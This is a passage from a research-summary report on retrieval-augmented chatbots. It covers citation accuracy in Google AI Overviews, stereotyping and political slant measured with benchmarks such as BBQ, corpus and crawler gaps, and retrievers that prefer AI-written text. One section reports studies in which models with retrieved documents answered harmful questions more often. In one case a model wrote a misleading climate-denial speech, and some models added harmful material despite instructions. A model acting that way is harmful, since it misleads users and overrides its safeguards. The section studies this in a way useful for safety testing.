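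Broadcasters have an interest in this subject because they want AI companies to use and credit their work on better terms, and the journalists were often judging how an assistant had treated their own employer's reporting. The researchers also asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it gave the assistants one more way to fail. These points make the 45% figure hard to apply to everyday use, but they don't explain why Gemini had three times as many sourcing problems as ChatGPT under the same conditions.

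The EBU's members have since looked for ways to repeat the study regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Other groups have published newer tests, including one by Forum AI in May 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement. Such answers could score well on both citation measures.

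### Google's AI Overviews

The largest audit of citations concerns the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results. Google has said that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this at Washington University in St. Louis. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single claims and compared each with the text of all the pages that the overview cited:

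| Result | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a Coachella festival ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned.

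About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims. If unsupported claims had occurred independently of one another, only about 22% of overviews with the average 13 claims would have had none, so they seem to cluster in particular overviews. A reader who checks one claim and finds it supported therefore has some reason to trust the rest, but not to assume that they are all correct.

The true rate may be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim taken from YouTube could look unsupported. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also did badly because forecasts changed before the researchers saved the pages. On the other hand, the researchers leniently accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if the link beside the claim pointed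 elsewhere.

According to NPR, Google replied that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and can run related searches in the background that go beyond the user's request. Drawing on several pages explains little, because the researchers compared each claim with all the cited pages together. The related searches may explain where some of the unsupported claims came from, but if Google used a page without citing it, readers still can't check the claim.

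A second audit found much weaker support for health answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. These figures imply a citation recall of about 40%, excluding statements whose sources the researchers could not fully read. One overview's advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head appeared on none of the cited pages.

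Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they checked only 74 overviews, and their trending searches were mostly short. Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and often described a person's situation in detail, so a good answer had to combine more information. The studies also used different automated checkers. Agnoli and colleagues' checker was often too strict, so they corrected their estimate using 100 statements that people had checked by hand.

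Overviews were also more likely to lack citations when a bad answer could do more damage. They had none for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, and 6.4% of low-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues then had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, and those with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the others.

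## Does retrieved text reduce or increase prejudice and political slant?

An answer can follow its sources closely and still be prejudiced or one-sided if the sources are, and audits of citations don't measure this. Those who hope retrieval will reduce bias expect documents about a person to displace a model's stereotypes about a group, as the CVs did in the recruiter's case. Critics expect the documents to introduce stereotypes of their own. Several teams have given models the same questions with and without retrieved text. Their results conflict, mainly because they chose different documents and measured bias in different ways.

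### The BBQ test and its score

BBQ, the test of stereotyping that many of these studies use, has both ambiguous and clear questions. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman haven't arrived, and the question is who the secretary was. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. The clear version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, so the correct answer is the man. Without the clear questions, a model could score perfectly by always answering "unknown".

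The score for ambiguous questions, called Diff-Bias, is

$$\text{Diff-Bias}=\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{counter}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

where the top line subtracts the number of answers that go against the stereotype from the number that fit it. Suppose a model answers 200 ambiguous questions and says "unknown" 150 times, picks the stereotyped person 35 times and the other person 15 times. Its score is (35 − 15)/200 = 0.10, usually written as 10.

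A model scores zero if it always says "unknown", but also if it never does and splits its guesses evenly, so readers need the share of "unknown" answers to interpret the score. For clear questions, the score is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer goes against it.

### A corpus made of stereotypes

Zhang and colleagues, who are not the team behind *The Other Side of the Coin*, collected 64,142 sentences on gender, race, age and religion from nine existing datasets. Each stereotype has an opposite. For example, the opposite of "women don't know how to drive" is "men don't know how to drive". The researchers made one corpus of stereotypes, one of opposites and one of both. For each BBQ question, they gave 16 models the ten sentences whose embeddings were closest to the question's. In the prompt, they described the sentences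 as "social impressions" and warned that they might be biased.

With stereotyped documents, the gender score of Qwen-72B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, rose from −0.45 to 12.21. The score of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, rose from 2.12 to 9.67. Opposite documents seem almost harmless by this measure, but the share of "unknown" answers tells a different story. Each question has only three possible answers, so the published figures are enough to work out how often the models chose each one:

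| Model | Documents | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Diff-Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | none | 98.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% | −0.45 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | stereotyped | 86.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% | 12.21 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | mixed | 89.4% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 5.80 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | opposite | 84.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | none | 95.9% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.12 |
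| o4-mini | stereotyped | 86.5% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 9.67 |
| o4-mini | mixed | 86.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 7.24 |
| o4-mini | opposite | 80.3% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 4.81 |

With opposite documents, Qwen-72B-Instruct gave stereotyped answers about 13 times as often as it did without retrieval. Its score stayed near zero only because it made nearly as many guesses in the other direction. o4-mini gave slightly more stereotyped answers with opposite documents than with stereotyped ones. Perhaps any generalisation about men and women makes a model more likely to treat gender as relevant to the question. The pattern also fits Joren and colleagues' finding that models decline to answer less often when they have documents, even insufficient ones.

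Stereotyped documents raised the gender score of all 16 models. For ten of them, the 95% confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap, which is a strict test. For any one of the other six, which include all three Japanese models and Qwen-14B-Instruct, the rise could be chance. But if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all 16 would have risen together once in 65,536 tries. Several of the models are closely related, so a shared rise by chance is more likely than that. Opposite documents lowered 13 of the 16 scores, four of them clearly. With the mixed corpus, eight scores rose and eight fell.

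The effect also depended on the kind of bias. These are averages for the six models with published results on all four kinds:

| Bias | No retrieval | Stereotyped | Mixed | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.6 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Race | 4.2 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Religion | 10.0 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Age | 28.9 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 10.9 |

Gender and race scores more than tripled with stereotyped documents. For religion, the intervals overlapped for every model. The average for age hardly changed, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 41.8 to 32.6 despite the stereotyped documents. The models' answers about age were already heavily stereotyped without the documents, which may have left less room for a rise. Documents expressing the opposite of the stereotypes cut the average for age by more than half.

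Clear questions were less affected because the question contains the evidence. o4-mini got about 96% of them right whichever corpus it used. Stereotyped documents still swayed some weaker models. Mistral's bias score on clear gender questions rose from 0.5 to 14.1, and GPT-3.5 went from favoring answers against the stereotype to favoring those that fit it. For the recruiter, this suggests that a strong model would usually rely on CVs that settle the question, whatever else it retrieved. The danger is greater when the CVs never mention the software and the retriever fills the gap with general remarks about older workers.

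Stereotypes about one group also affected answers about others. Zhang and colleagues asked about physical appearance, nationality, disability and sexual orientation, which the corpus wasn't meant to cover. Qwen-7B-Instruct's score on appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5, but its score on sexual orientation didn't change. The main effect also appeared in Chinese and Japanese tests with machine-translated documents. The average gender score rose from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese.

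### Ordinary text

In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) tested retrieval from ordinary text rather than deliberately stereotyped text, and found that it usually reduced bias. They used two corpora: WikiText-103, a selection of good Wikipedia articles, and a random 0.5% of C4, a huge collection of web pages. The system retrieved five passages of about 250 words for each question.

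Their main test gives a model a sentence with a blank and two words to choose from, one of which completes a stereotype. In one example, Julius has experience with rescuing "men" or "women" in distress. The score for each sentence is

$$\max\{0,\ \log P(s)-\log P(a)\}$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the stereotyped word and $P(a)$ the probability of the alternative. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If the model prefers the alternative, the score is zero. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct were:

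| Setting | No retrieval | WikiText-103 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, nine of the ten bias types declined with retrieval, but bias about wealth and social class rose from 2.07 to about 2.5. The reduction is modest. For a single sentence, a score of 2.72 means the stereotyped word is about 15 times as probable as the alternative, and 2.33 means it is about ten times as probable.

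The second row only partly fits the paper's subtitle, *When External Context Helps and Reasoning Hurts*. Reasoning alone barely changed the score. The score rose sharply when the model had to reason from retrieved documents, so retrieval made the bias worse when the model was told to reason. Parihar and Cheng suggest that writing out reasons strengthens stereotyped associations because the model has to justify its choice. About 75% of the words in its explanations also occurred in the retrieved passages. The second row is more relevant to the many current models that reason before answering, although a model trained to reason may behave differently from a small 2024 model told to do so.

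The reduction didn't fully carry over to a second model either. On the same sentences, Mistral 7B's score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with WikiText-103 and 1.56 with C4, and seven of the ten bias types got worse with both. Its scores fell on two other tests, in which software compares the tone of models' free writing about different groups. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

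### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of corpus probably explains most of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues searched a corpus of sentences chosen because they expressed a stereotype or its opposite, and retrieved the ten closest to the question. A Wikipedia passage retrieved for the sentence about Julius might describe a sea rescue and contain nothing general about men or women. StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, three older collections of stereotyped sentences, supplied documents for one study and questions for the other.

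Length also matters, because the surrounding text in a 250-word passage dilutes a prejudiced remark, while a one-sentence document contains nothing else. Parihar and Cheng criticize earlier work on this point and argue that varied text counteracts stereotypes. The passages may also have been mostly irrelevant and only lowered the model's confidence in either word. Running the test with randomly chosen passages could separate these explanations.

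Both studies tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, so model choice alone doesn't explain the difference. That model's gender score on BBQ rose from 5.7 to 14.7 with stereotyped documents. But Mistral's results show that the same ordinary passages can push two models in different directions.

The two scores also respond differently to uncertainty. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped word in one sentence by a log-probability gap of 1 and the alternative in another by the same amount. The second sentence counts as zero, so the average is 0.5, whereas in Diff-Bias the two preferences cancel out. If retrieved text halves both gaps, the average falls to 0.25. The model looks less biased because it is less certain, although its preferences are still evenly split.

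More importantly, the sentence test has no "unknown" option. On BBQ, much of the harm came from models that had been answering "unknown" and began to guess, a change the sentence test can't detect. Nobody has yet run both corpora through both tests, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. The evidence suggests that a corpus of ordinary articles has a small effect that varies by model. The large increases in bias come from documents that express stereotypes and closely match the question.

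### When the documents are clean

*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing stereotyped documents from the corpus eliminates bias in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. The researchers used three tests: the BBQ bias benchmark, a test of toxic language in conversation, and a task in which the model predicts from a student's details whether the student scored high or low in reading. For each test, they prepared six versions of the corpus, with the share of unfair documents ranging from 0% to 100%. In the unfair reading data, for instance, every girl had a high score and every boy a low one.

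A corpus with 20% unfair documents was enough to produce biased answers, and fairness generally got worse as that share rose. But fairness also declined when the corpus contained no unfair documents. All four models became less fair in predicting reading scores, and the GPT models became less fair in most of the bias categories of the other two tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence, as the models chose "unknown" less often and gave more biased answers when the prompt included documents. The BBQ figures for Qwen and o4-mini show the same pattern.

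Their clean corpus was unusual, however. For BBQ, each clean document was an unambiguous question with its correct answer, which picked out a person. A model that reads several of these may copy the pattern and pick a person even when the question is ambiguous. An encyclopedia article or a company handbook wouldn't have this effect. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues raise a related problem with adapting such tests in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Each BBQ question belongs with a particular text, and when these texts are combined into a searchable corpus, the retriever may return the wrong one.

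Hu and colleagues also removed unfair documents about one kind of bias while leaving in those about another. Biased material about nationality or sexual orientation could still make GPT-4o less fair on questions about race. But answers about physical appearance and social class tended to become fairer when the corpus contained other kinds of bias. A company that checked its files only for sexism and racism could therefore miss other documents that affect answers about gender and race, and it couldn't easily predict which ones.

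*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found a similar loss of caution with a much more natural corpus, Wikipedia. It tested eleven models on 5,592 questions they should refuse, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, including misinformation and political campaigning. Eight models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest, at 0.7% when the retrieved documents were safe.

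Few of the documents were to blame. Two language models judged 94.7% of the retrieved sets to be safe, and Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with them. Its rate with unsafe documents was 31.5%, so the total is

$$0.947\times 7.9\%+0.053\times 31.5\%\approx 9.2\%$$

Removing every unsafe document would have lowered the rate by only about 1.3 points. In one case, a model wrote a misleading speech in favor of climate change denial using a text that explained why people deny climate change and how to answer them. In other cases, models added harmful material from memory despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to a prompt that asks for a summary of sources.

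A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), supports only part of this. It controlled which documents five open models received. Harmful answers were most common when a document contained the requested information. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, most of the models stayed close to their usual rate, with Qwen-2.5-7B the main exception. All five models were safest with random documents, partly because they replied that the information wasn't there. Some of the "safe" sets in the earlier study may therefore have contained useful details that the judges didn't flag. In both studies, a model's behavior without documents was a poor guide to its behavior with them.

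### Accuracy for different groups

A system can treat groups unequally without expressing any stereotype, simply by being wrong more often about one of them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, who are not the Wu and colleagues of *ClashEval*, measured this using 48 topics that Wikipedia editors work on. They named two articles, one from a group about women and one from a group about men, and asked the model which was relevant to the topic. It could also answer "both", "neither" or that it lacked the information to decide. Each situation had 4,800 questions, and the generator was again Llama 3 8B Instruct. These are the shares of correct answers for four of the six methods they compared:

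| Method | Only the woman's article is relevant | Only the man's article is relevant | Neither is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.5% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Plain retrieval | 44.2% | 48.0% | 21.6% |
| Iter-RetGen | 47.8% | 47.6% | 17.1% |
| FLARE | 39.0% | 36.4% | 65.7% |

There was hardly any gap between women and men without retrieval, but plain retrieval produced one of almost four points to women's disadvantage. Iter-RetGen, which alternates between searching and writing, had almost no gap. FLARE, which decides while writing whether to search, had a smaller gap in women's favor and was less accurate for both groups. With only 48 topics, a few unusual ones could account for differences of this size.

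The largest change is in the last column, where neither article was relevant. Plain retrieval cut the share of correct answers by more than half, because the model picked an article instead of saying "neither". Its picks favored the woman's article by 58% to 42%, compared with 53% to 47% without retrieval. The system was therefore less likely to recognise a relevant article about a woman but more likely to choose an irrelevant one, so it would be misleading to call it simply biased for or against women.

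Wu and colleagues found that the most accurate method was not the fairest in any of their eight comparisons, which included articles about Europeans and non-Europeans. A developer who picks a method by accuracy alone would not notice the gap between groups. These tests supply articles about both groups by design, so they don't measure who is missing from a corpus.

### Political slant

Researchers have studied politics much less than gender. BOLD, one of the free-writing tests that Parihar and Cheng used, includes unfinished sentences about political ideologies for the model to complete. Software classifies how favorably each completion portrays its subject. The bias score is the standard deviation between ideologies. If 40% of completions about one ideology were negative, 20% about a second and none about a third, the score would be 20. Equal percentages would score zero, even if every completion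 were negative.

| Model | Portrayal | No retrieval | WikiText-103 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Positive | 13.1 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Negative | 24.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Positive | 10.2 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Negative | 23.6 | 30.0 | 33.8 |

Both models spread their praise more evenly across ideologies when they had documents. Llama's criticism also became slightly more even, while Mistral's became less even. However, the test measures how a model describes ideologies, not whether it takes a side on a policy question such as rent control.

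Zhao and colleagues describe a more direct test from their own earlier work. They took pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic, had a language model write a neutral question for each pair, and offered the two statements as possible answers. The remaining statements served as the corpus. They report that bias passes through such a system in a linear way. If $r$ is the share of retrieved passages that lean to one side, the slant of the answers is roughly

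$$a+b\,r$$

where $b$ shows how strongly the generator follows the passages and $a$ is the slant that remains when none of them lean that way.

In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) studied disputes over COVID-19 treatments, using about 1,100 scientific articles from 2020 to 2022. Some articles promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed official standards. The researchers used patterns in the wording to identify three contrasts in outlook, then chose the five most extreme articles at each end of each contrast, 30 in all. Four models then answered questions using articles from one end at a time.

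The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature $T$, a word with original probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A low temperature makes answers more predictable. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first word's probability rises to about 98% at a temperature of 0.1 and stays near 61% at 0.9.

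At every temperature, answers written with retrieved articles resembled the chosen outlook more closely than answers from memory did. Describing the outlook in the prompt and telling the model to reflect it increased the resemblance further. The resemblance was weakest at the lowest temperature, and this effect was statistically significant but tiny. For Qwen, the model that followed the articles most closely, similarity in meaning stayed between about 0.85 and 0.864 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Changing a system's temperature is therefore unlikely to make it noticeably less slanted.

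The similarity scores also can't distinguish slant from accurate reporting. The basic prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text, and even a fair summary of an article on hydroxychloroquine would share much of its vocabulary and meaning. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to stay strictly neutral, its wording moved away from the articles more than its meaning did. No human readers judged whether the answers were one-sided, and Salari and colleagues say such a check may be needed. They also say the findings may not extend beyond medicine.

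None of these experiments tests the proposed rule that landlords and tenants should each fill two of the four places in the prompt. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who changed the share of stereotyped documents in the gender corpus step by step and filled the rest with opposites:

| Model | No retrieval | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 10.0 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
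| Qwen-14B-Instruct | −2.4 | −8.4 | −5.3 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Both rows rise fairly steadily, much as the linear formula predicts, but they start at different values. With an even mixture, the larger model scored close to zero, while the smaller one still leaned clearly towards stereotypes, more than it had without any documents. If political slant behaves similarly, retrieved text that gives landlords and tenants equal space could produce a balanced answer from one model and an answer that favours landlords from another.

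## Whose documents are in the corpus, and which are picked

In most of the experiments on prejudice and political slant, researchers chose which documents the models saw. In a working system, the selection depends on what people have written, which sites allow crawlers, and which documents the retriever scores highly. Any of these can bias an answer even if every document is accurate and nobody means to mislead.

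### What nobody has written

The first RAG system searched only Wikipedia, and chatbots still rely on it heavily. Wikipedia has 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, as Adair notes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), but its coverage is uneven. Roughly one in five biographies in the English edition is about a woman. If a retriever answered a request for five notable chemists by picking biographies at random from a collection with that mix, the chance that all five were men would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though gender played no part in the selection.

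Part of the gap reflects who had the chance to become a notable chemist, so it is hard to say what share would be fair. The makeup of Wikipedia's contributors adds to the gap. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality, cites research on the predominance of Western, young, white and male perspectives, and notes that the sources Wikipedia cites often have authors from similar groups. Wikipedia also requires published sources, so a village whose history nobody has published will probably have no article. Each language edition is separate, so a subject with a long article in one may have none in another.

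A corpus of medical guidelines can have a similar gap. Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic asks how to treat a patient with a headache after a fall, and every guideline in the corpus comes from a rich country. The system correctly reports that some patients need a CT scan within the hour, but the nearest scanner is a day's drive away. The answer is grounded in the guidelines and may be medically sound, but it doesn't help the nurse decide what to do without a scanner.

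### Blocked crawlers and licensed news

AI companies can't use some documents, or have been asked not to. A website can publish a file called robots.txt listing pages that crawlers should avoid, though compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on thousands of news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings organisation, had classified as reputable or as sources of misinformation. They also requested each site's homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which sites blocked the requests.

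| Measure | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| File bars at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in the file | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| Site refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Site refuses both Anthropic crawlers | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The first two rows cover only sites that have a robots.txt file. The share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

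Many of these rules apply to crawlers that collect training data, so they don't directly affect retrieval. The rules for ChatGPT-User matter more, because it fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with less than 3% of the misinformation sites. The sample had 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so 17% were misinformation sites. If ChatGPT obeyed all the rules for ChatGPT-User, misinformation sites would make up about 26% of the sites it could still read.

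That estimate counts sites, not the pages a search would return, and a good search engine should rank most of the misinformation far down. Misinformation sites also blocked ClaudeBot as often as reputable sites did, so the gap in the files overstates the gap in actual access. The researchers didn't check whether crawlers obeyed the files. Still, when a newspaper blocks crawlers to protect its work, the news available to chatbot users gets slightly worse.

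Publishers often block crawlers because they want AI companies to pay. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, among others, while *The New York Times* sued it in 2023. Contracts and lawsuits therefore partly determine which newspapers a system can read. Unlike a large publisher, a small local paper may have nobody to negotiate for it, even if it is the only outlet that covers its town council.

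### Which sites chatbots cite

Being readable doesn't guarantee being cited. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, leaving out questions that mainly concerned other countries than the United States. The chatbots cited 7,675 websites, but the top 25 received 23.8% of all citations. Within those 25, the shares were:

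| Kind of site | Share of the top 25's citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 33.0% | 7.9% |
| Wikipedia | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Academic and scientific | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| Social media, including Reddit and YouTube | 8.8% | 2.1% |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only the top 25 sites. News outlets hardly appear among those sites, but they may still receive many citations in total, because three-quarters of all citations went to less frequently cited sites, most of which appeared only once.

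The mixture of sources depends on what people ask. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking that the search-data company Ahrefs keeps up to date, lists Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider at the top. Amazon would probably rank lower for questions about vaccines.

Which sites ChatGPT cites can also change quickly. In October 2026 Southern reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health sites, research sites and regulators had risen in ChatGPT's American rankings, while explanatory sites had fallen. A month later, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90%, though the publishers' positions in Google's results had stayed stable. Both reports come from the trade press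 for search marketers, who have a commercial interest in the subject. But they fit the idea that a chatbot's maker can change whose work people see without anyone editing a page. Southern adds that most answers to free users who weren't logged in involved no search, so the choice of documents didn't affect those answers.

### The language of the question

Border disputes are a good test of whether the language of a question affects the answer, because the countries involved often have different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) compiled questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. For 90 of the territories, no single country was in control.

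*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested a system that retrieves documents before answering questions about territorial disputes. One case was the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which six countries dispute. Most of the documents the system retrieved were neutral or irrelevant. Among those that took a side, one claimant dominated only when the question was in Vietnamese, so the language of the question affected which opinions reached the generator, GPT-4o.

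The language of the question also affected how GPT-4o interpreted a document. The system retrieved the same neutral English document whatever the question's language. Asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" and explained that the documents showed Vietnam's claims to be "well-established and recognized in its legal framework". Asked in simplified Chinese, it answered that the islands belonged to China. Balancing the retrieved documents wouldn't correct a difference like this, because the document was the same.

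Adding English documents didn't make the answers agree either. The answers to Malay, Tagalog and English questions didn't change, but the answers to Chinese ones switched to "Vietnam", even though the added documents were mostly neutral. This is a single case with a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur. But someone who asks in only one language may not know that a neighbour who asks in another is given a different country as the answer. The searches for when people "came to America" had the same problem, even though they were all in English.

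### Short, early and literal matches

Even a well-stocked corpus is of little use if the retriever overlooks the right document. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested retrievers that use embeddings by changing one feature of a document at a time. They used 250 questions for each feature and found that the retrievers gave higher scores to documents that

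- had the answer near the beginning
- were short, with little besides the sentence that contained the answer
- spelled a name exactly as the question did, so that "Gomes" was a poor match for "Gomez"
- repeated the name from the question.

The researchers then tested whether these preferences outweighed the presence of the answer. For the question of who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document contained the game's title twice, followed by a sentence saying that it had received mixed reviews. The other contained a sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, surrounded by unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time.

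Hardly anyone writes pages like the second one, and cutting documents into passages would separate the useful sentence from much of the padding, so the test overstates how often retrievers fail. But it does show which features retrievers favor, and these give a short web page that repeats the question and answers it in the first line an advantage over a careful report that covers the same point on page 40. Generators seem to favor similar features, since Wan and colleagues found that a passage became more persuasive when it opened with a statement that it was about the question.

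Keyword search can work better than embedding search when the answer may be anywhere in a long document. In *SAGE* (2026), a test of retrieval for research agents, the keyword method BM25 consistently beat embedding retrievers. The documents averaged 13,376 tokens. Embeddings did better in an earlier test, BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents were half as long and the first 512 tokens contained the answer for 86.5% of the questions. A company that chooses a retriever based on one published test may therefore choose the wrong one for its own files.

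### A preference for AI-written text

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that embedding retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Such a bias would favour a style of writing regardless of its content.

Later work confirmed the result but traced it to how developers train retrievers, which often uses MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions paired with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after this training. On a set of scientific claims, Contriever initially scored 27.7 for ranking the right human passage first and 22.7 for AI rewrites. After training, it scored 24.0 for the human passages and 31.0 for the AI ones. Retrievers without this training had no consistent preference. One favoured AI text on the scientific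 claims and human text on general questions.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 sets of documents. Their score looks at the top five results and gives more weight to higher places:

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{human}}w_i-\sum_{i\in\text{AI}}w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

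Here $i$ is a place in the ranking. If human passages hold places 1, 3 and 5 and AI passages hold places 2 and 4, the score is 0.28. If the two kinds swap places, it is −0.28. All five retrievers that had been built around relevance training favoured AI text on all 14 sets, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers also took three retrievers without such training and trained them on MS MARCO. On that collection, their scores changed as follows:

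| Retriever | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.280 | 0.012 |
| E5 | 0.094 | −0.044 |
| SimCSE | 0.384 | −0.053 |

The training removed a preference for human text here and left at most a slight preference for AI text. On some other sets, the final preference for AI text was much stronger.

It is less certain why retrievers favor AI-generated text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that they overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in the training data tend to be more predictable, as AI text is, so a retriever could learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. But predictability alone was only very weakly related to the retrievers' scores, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.03. Xion and Nejdl's test of the idea did little better than chance.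 Predictability may be one of several features that relevant passages and AI text share.

### How much AI text chatbots already cite

AI-written text is now common enough for this preference to matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the web pages a crawler could read in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on more than five million pages and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share was 27.5% among the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% among the best-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard.

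Estimates of how much AI-written text chatbots cite vary widely. Allaham and Diakopoulos classified about 16% of the sources they could read as AI-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. They regard the figure as a minimum, because their detector missed nearly a third of the articles from sites known for AI content. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) put the figure for ChatGPT at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They work for Graphite, a marketing company, and most of their questions asked for the best products, businesses or places, which are common subjects of mass-produced articles. On their other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. Their figures also include texts that mix human and AI writing.

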